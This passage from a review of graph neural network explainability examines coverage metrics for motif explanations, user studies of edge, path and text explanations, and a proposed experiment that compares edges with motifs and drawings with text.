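Coverage is still useful for describing how close the motifs lie to the graphs in a class. In one artificial dataset, each graph has a star, grid, lollipop or tree attached. Saha and Bandyopadhyay compared a set of the correct shapes with a set of random graphs. For the lollipop class, the random graphs received higher class scores but much lower coverage, and the class score alone would have suggested that they were typical of the class. Other random graphs also received the lollipop label with high confidence, so the classifier apparently assigns that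 label whenever it detects none of the other three shapes.

In another dataset, graphs in each class could contain either of two shapes. Motif sets with both shapes had much higher coverage than sets with only one, although their class scores were similar. Saha and Bandyopadhyay propose to stop generating motifs once coverage levels off. This rule can stop too early, because coverage levelled off early for the one-shape sets even though adding the other shape would have raised it. The proof behind the rule is also flawed, because it subtracts one upper bound on risk from another, which does not bound the difference between the risks.

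The comparison on MUTAG used ten motifs per method for the mutagenic class. XGNN and GNNInterpreter generate motifs, while PAGE finds them in the dataset. With ten motifs, the maximum overlap is 9.

| Method | Class score | Coverage (± 0.12) | Greedy gain area | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 6.6 |
| PAGE | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5.6 |

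The class scores are nearly equal, but GNNInterpreter's coverage is clearly lower. Its motifs were disconnected and chemically invalid. But coverage does not measure whether a molecule contains the motif, so it cannot replace data-grounded fidelity.

The measures also revealed a problem with a classifier of molecules that inhibit HIV. GNNInterpreter and PAGE reached coverages of 0.81 and 0.74 for the inhibiting class, but their motifs had average class scores of only 0.45 and 0.58. When Saha and Bandyopadhyay deleted one random atom from each of 50 molecules that the classifier had labelled as inhibitors, 67% of the labels changed. They conclude that the classifier had memorised particular molecules, in which case there may be no general motif to find.

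## Checking that people can use the explanation

An explanation can pass every check against the classifier and still be hard to use. One argument for motifs is that people find them easier to understand than edges. No published study appears to have tested this by showing people edge and motif explanations of the same graph classifier.

Several papers on motifs assume that people can use the explanations instead of testing whether they can. Perotti and colleagues leave usability to future work. Lu and colleagues, who developed GNNAnatomy, call graphlets "inherently intuitive" because they are small, but they support this with case studies and a comparison with another method. Yu and Gao say that sharing motifs across graphs leads to "better interpretation", but their comparison of motifs with edges measures only the classifier's output.

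Research on drawing networks provides some indirect support. In *Motif Simplification*, Dunne and Shneiderman replace three common patterns with simple symbols: fans (a hub and the nodes connected only to it), connectors (nodes that link the same few others) and cliques. According to the dissertation *Measuring and improving the readability of network visualizations*, these symbols help people do better on many network analysis tasks. But those tasks concern the network itself, and someone who can find a clique faster may be no better at predicting what a classifier will do with it.

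Larger structures may also be difficult for people to understand. In *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024) point out that the same subgraph can look different in two drawings, which makes comparison hard, and that following many connections is tiring. A familiar name such as "nitro group" avoids both problems, but an unfamiliar five-node shape has no such name. Habibi and colleagues found only two papers on helping people understand explanations of graph neural networks, and one describes a recommendation tool that uses no explanation method.

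### Preference and performance

Some user studies record which explanation people prefer, how satisfied they are with it, or whether they accept it. Others measure how well people do on a task with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new graph, editing a graph to change the output, or spotting a wrong prediction. People may prefer a persuasive explanation even if it misdescribes the classifier.

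Most user studies of explanations for graph neural networks measure which explanation people prefer. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) is unusual in covering whole-graph classification. Its graphs are sentences from film reviews, with edges between related words, and each is classified as positive or negative. For each question, participants saw a sentence, its sentiment and several explanations with the important parts in darker colours, and chose the best explanation. Each person answered 10 of the 32 questions.

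The question to participants was why the sentence is negative or positive, not why the classifier labelled it that way. The instructions use the example "is more of an ordeal than an amusement". They recommend an explanation that highlights "ordeal" and present one that highlights "more than" as poor. If the classifier had relied on "more than", participants who followed the instructions would have rejected the accurate explanation.

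Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, studied how readily people accept subgraph explanations for node classification on Cora, a citation network of research papers. Ten people each rated ten subgraphs on a five-point scale, not counting one person whom the researchers excluded for giving every question the same answer. Half of the subgraphs reproduced the GNN's original prediction well, and half did not.

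People accepted a subgraph much more readily if it reproduced the model's prediction, and more readily still if removing a small part of it also changed the prediction sharply. Liu and colleagues call reproducing the prediction "simulatability". Other researchers use that word for how well a person can predict the model's output, which Liu and colleagues' participants did not have to do.

The main result is partly a product of the questions. Participants saw bar charts of the class probabilities for the full graph and for the subgraph, and rated how far they would accept the subgraph's probabilities in place of the full graph's. They could answer largely by checking whether the two charts looked alike. The subgraphs were also designed to contain no cycles, so the study provides no evidence about explanations that contain them.

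### Doctors judging drug predictions

*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the closest study to a direct test. It presents DrugExplorer, a tool they developed for experts who look for new uses of existing drugs. The tool's graph neural network predicts links between drugs and diseases in a large graph of biomedical knowledge, rather than classifying whole graphs.

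Twelve medical professionals each reviewed 16 predictions, four in each of four conditions, and decided for each one whether the drug could treat the disease. In three conditions, they saw an explanation from GraphMask, shown as paths from the drug to the disease, as a subgraph, or as lists of important neighbouring nodes. In the fourth, they saw only the network's confidence score. Because GraphMask supplied all the explanations, the study mainly compares ways of presenting similar information.

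| Explanation | Correct judgments out of 48 | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 38 | 3.5 | 58 |
| Subgraph | 32 | 3.2 | 92 |
| Nodes | 26 | 2.7 | 93 |
| None | 26 | 2.4 | 18 |

People were significantly more accurate and more confident with paths than with nodes or no explanation. The only significant advantage of paths over subgraphs was that people took less time. Neither subgraphs nor nodes significantly improved accuracy or confidence over no explanation.

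Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, report that path explanations raised accuracy by 46% and confidence by 49%. These differences are the same as in the table, and the participants and tasks also match, so this appears to be a second report of the same study and should not count as a replication. Huang and colleagues describe the study as a small pilot.

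Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so a person who accepted all of them would have been right 75% of the time, equivalent to 36 out of 48. People with path explanations did only slightly better than that. Some of their advantage over the other groups could therefore come from being more willing to accept predictions. Separate scores for the four wrong predictions would show whether they were better at spotting errors.

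Three of the twelve participants also changed their opinions of the three types of explanation as they used them. During the tutorial, one of them said that "the subgraph one is so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same person said that the paths gave all the necessary information more directly, and that the subgraph was just more visually appealing. A study that recorded only first impressions would have missed these changes.

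Wang and colleagues attribute the success of paths to their resemblance to medical reasoning. An expert might explain that ibuprofen blocks the enzyme COX, which a biological pathway needs to produce substances that cause pain. A path has the same form. When participants had only lists of nodes, two looked for nodes that the drug and the disease shared, and others filled in the connection from their own knowledge.

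This result is a reason to choose a vocabulary that matches how readers already think, which is part of the argument for decoupling. The subgraphs were larger than the paths and did no better, so the result does not show that larger units are better. Chemists often reason with functional groups, so motifs may suit them for the same reason that paths suited these doctors, but nobody has measured whether they do.

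Readers can misinterpret even a well-matched drawing. In DrugExplorer, a thicker line means the edge mattered more to the prediction, but a reader can easily take it to mean a stronger biological effect. Three participants found such differences between the explanation and real biology confusing.

### Whether language is the better vocabulary

Two studies suggest that words might be preferable to drawings of edges or motifs. Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, use a language model to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative. They showed 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners explanations of two kinds of prediction about single nodes in a network: whether a basketball player earns more than the median salary, and how highly viewers rate a film.

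Participants rated GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature scores, the narrative, and the two together on eight five-point questions. The narrative scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer on four:

| Question | GNNExplainer | Narrative | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it understandable? | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Is it clear and thorough? | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Is it convincing? | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
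| Is it suitable for communicating with others? | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Ratings of trust, insight, confidence in the prediction and intended future use did not differ significantly. The combination scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer alone on all eight questions, and 19 of the 20 participants considered narratives a useful addition.

The narratives added reasons that were not in GNNExplainer's output. In one example, GNNExplainer had given high scores to a player's position and number of games. The narrative added that players in that position often earn more and that playing often is a sign of competence. These reasons are plausible and come from general knowledge, but GNNExplainer's scores do not show that the network used them. Including them could make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

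Cedro and Martens distinguish a narrative from a plain description, which lists the important features and connections without a story. The survey did not include descriptions, so it cannot show whether people liked the narratives because they were written in words or because they added reasons. It also had no task with a right answer.

Armgaan and colleagues ran a larger survey for GnnXemplar. Sixty people each answered five questions by choosing whether they preferred a written explanation or a subgraph drawing of the same explanation. They chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. All the explanations were for predictions about single nodes.

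The exception was a question with a deliberately small and simple subgraph, which Armgaan and colleagues included to check that people were not choosing text automatically. Text won by 36 votes to 24, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.0775). This is weak evidence that the preference disappears for small drawings, because another question split 38 to 22, which is significant and differs by only two people's votes. With 60 voters, a 36–24 split is compatible with a true preference for text of about 47% to 71%.

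The case for text is strongest for large neighbourhoods with many attributes, where a drawing can contain hundreds of nodes. Motifs are usually small, but the result still matters for them.

*From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) adds little to this evidence because the researchers rated the explanations themselves. They compared explanations from their own text-generating method, GSPELL, with those from GNNExplainer on ten node-classification tasks. They hid which method had produced each explanation, but they may have recognised GSPELL's output.

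A text explanation also has to describe the graph in terms of some unit, such as edges or motifs. The basketball narrative refers to nodes 62, 302, 233 and 26 and the connections between them, so it describes structure in much the same terms as the edge explanation. GnnXemplar's rules refer to neighbours, numbers of connections and the classes predicted nearby. A sentence about a molecule could mention two nitrogen–oxygen bonds or one nitro group, which is the same choice between edges and motifs as in a drawing.

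Language is better than a drawing for stating a count, a threshold or an absence, as in "more than 62 of these 105 pairs of regions are connected". A drawing is better for a shape that has no name, because a sentence would have to list its connections one by one. The choice between edges and motifs is separate from the choice between words and drawings, and a useful study would vary both.

### A study that would settle the question

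Performance studies can easily be too small, as work on text classifiers shows. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers in three groups saw 40 film reviews with explanations of a model's predictions, then guessed its output for 20 reviews without explanations. Their accuracy was 68% after explanations from LIME, 69% after explanations from the model's attention weights and 75% after random explanations. Accuracy varied so much within groups that none of these differences was significant.

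*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested 173 participants, about 25 per group, on two tasks. They guessed a model's output for a review, then edited the review to reduce the model's confidence. None of the explanations improved the guesses, but two types helped with the edits, so an experiment with only one of these tasks would have given an incomplete answer.

The following design for molecules draws on these lessons. It varies the units and the presentation separately, using one trained classifier and one set of molecules. For a molecule in which the classifier needs the whole nitro group, four groups of participants would see:

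| | Edges | Motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, each marked 0.8 | One outlined nitro group, marked 0.8 |
| Text | "Deleting either nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers the probability by 0.8." | "Deleting the nitro group lowers the probability by 0.8." |

A fifth group would see the molecules and the classifier's predictions without explanations. All four explanations select the same bonds, so their Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻ are identical, and differences in accuracy can't be mistaken for differences in readability. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) instead varied accuracy deliberately, using time-series explanations that overlapped the true reason by 55%, 70%, 85% or 100%.

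That study also provides a suitable training procedure, in which people make 20 predictions and learn the classifier's actual answer after each one. Participants in the molecule study would then complete three tasks:

1. Predict the classifier's output for 24 new molecules, without explanations. Showing explanations here could give away the answer if they merely signal the class.
2. Predict whether a given deletion would change the output. Half of the deletions should remove single bonds and half whole groups, so that the questions favour neither vocabulary.
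3. Decide whether a prediction is wrong, given the molecule, the prediction and, except in the fifth group, the explanation.

The 24 molecules in the first task should include six for each combination of true class and predicted class, so that the classifier is wrong on exactly half of them. A chemist who answers from chemical knowledge alone would then score only 50%, even with perfect knowledge of which molecules are mutagenic. Someone who gives the same answer every time would also score 50%, so a higher score would require some knowledge of the classifier.

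The classifier's errors should follow patterns that participants could learn during training. For example, Wu and colleagues' classifier tends to treat the isocyanate group as safe. A chemist who has understood the explanations should predict the output "non-mutagenic" for a new molecule where this group is decisive, even though the chemist knows that the classifier is probably wrong.

The study needs both chemists and people without chemical training, since a name such as "nitro group" may help only those who already know it. Suppose average accuracy on the first task is about 65%, and people's underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 31 people per group, or about 123 per group for a 5-point difference. Chemists are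 harder to recruit, so the study could include them in the two drawing conditions only, which would take about 62 chemists in total to detect a 10-point difference.

If people perform better with motifs than with edges in both drawings and text, the motifs help, whereas better performance with text than with drawings for both edges and motifs means the language helps. Participants should also say which explanation style they prefer, but only after finishing the tasks and seeing examples of the other styles. Researchers can then check whether the preferred style is also the one that improves performance.

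Because every condition uses the same bonds, the experiment doesn't test a common complaint about edge methods, that they select scattered bonds. A second experiment could show people each method's own output, with the fidelity of each explanation reported alongside. Brain networks would need a separate study, because a motif connecting several named regions usually has no established name, and neuroscientists may find it no easier to remember than a list of connections.
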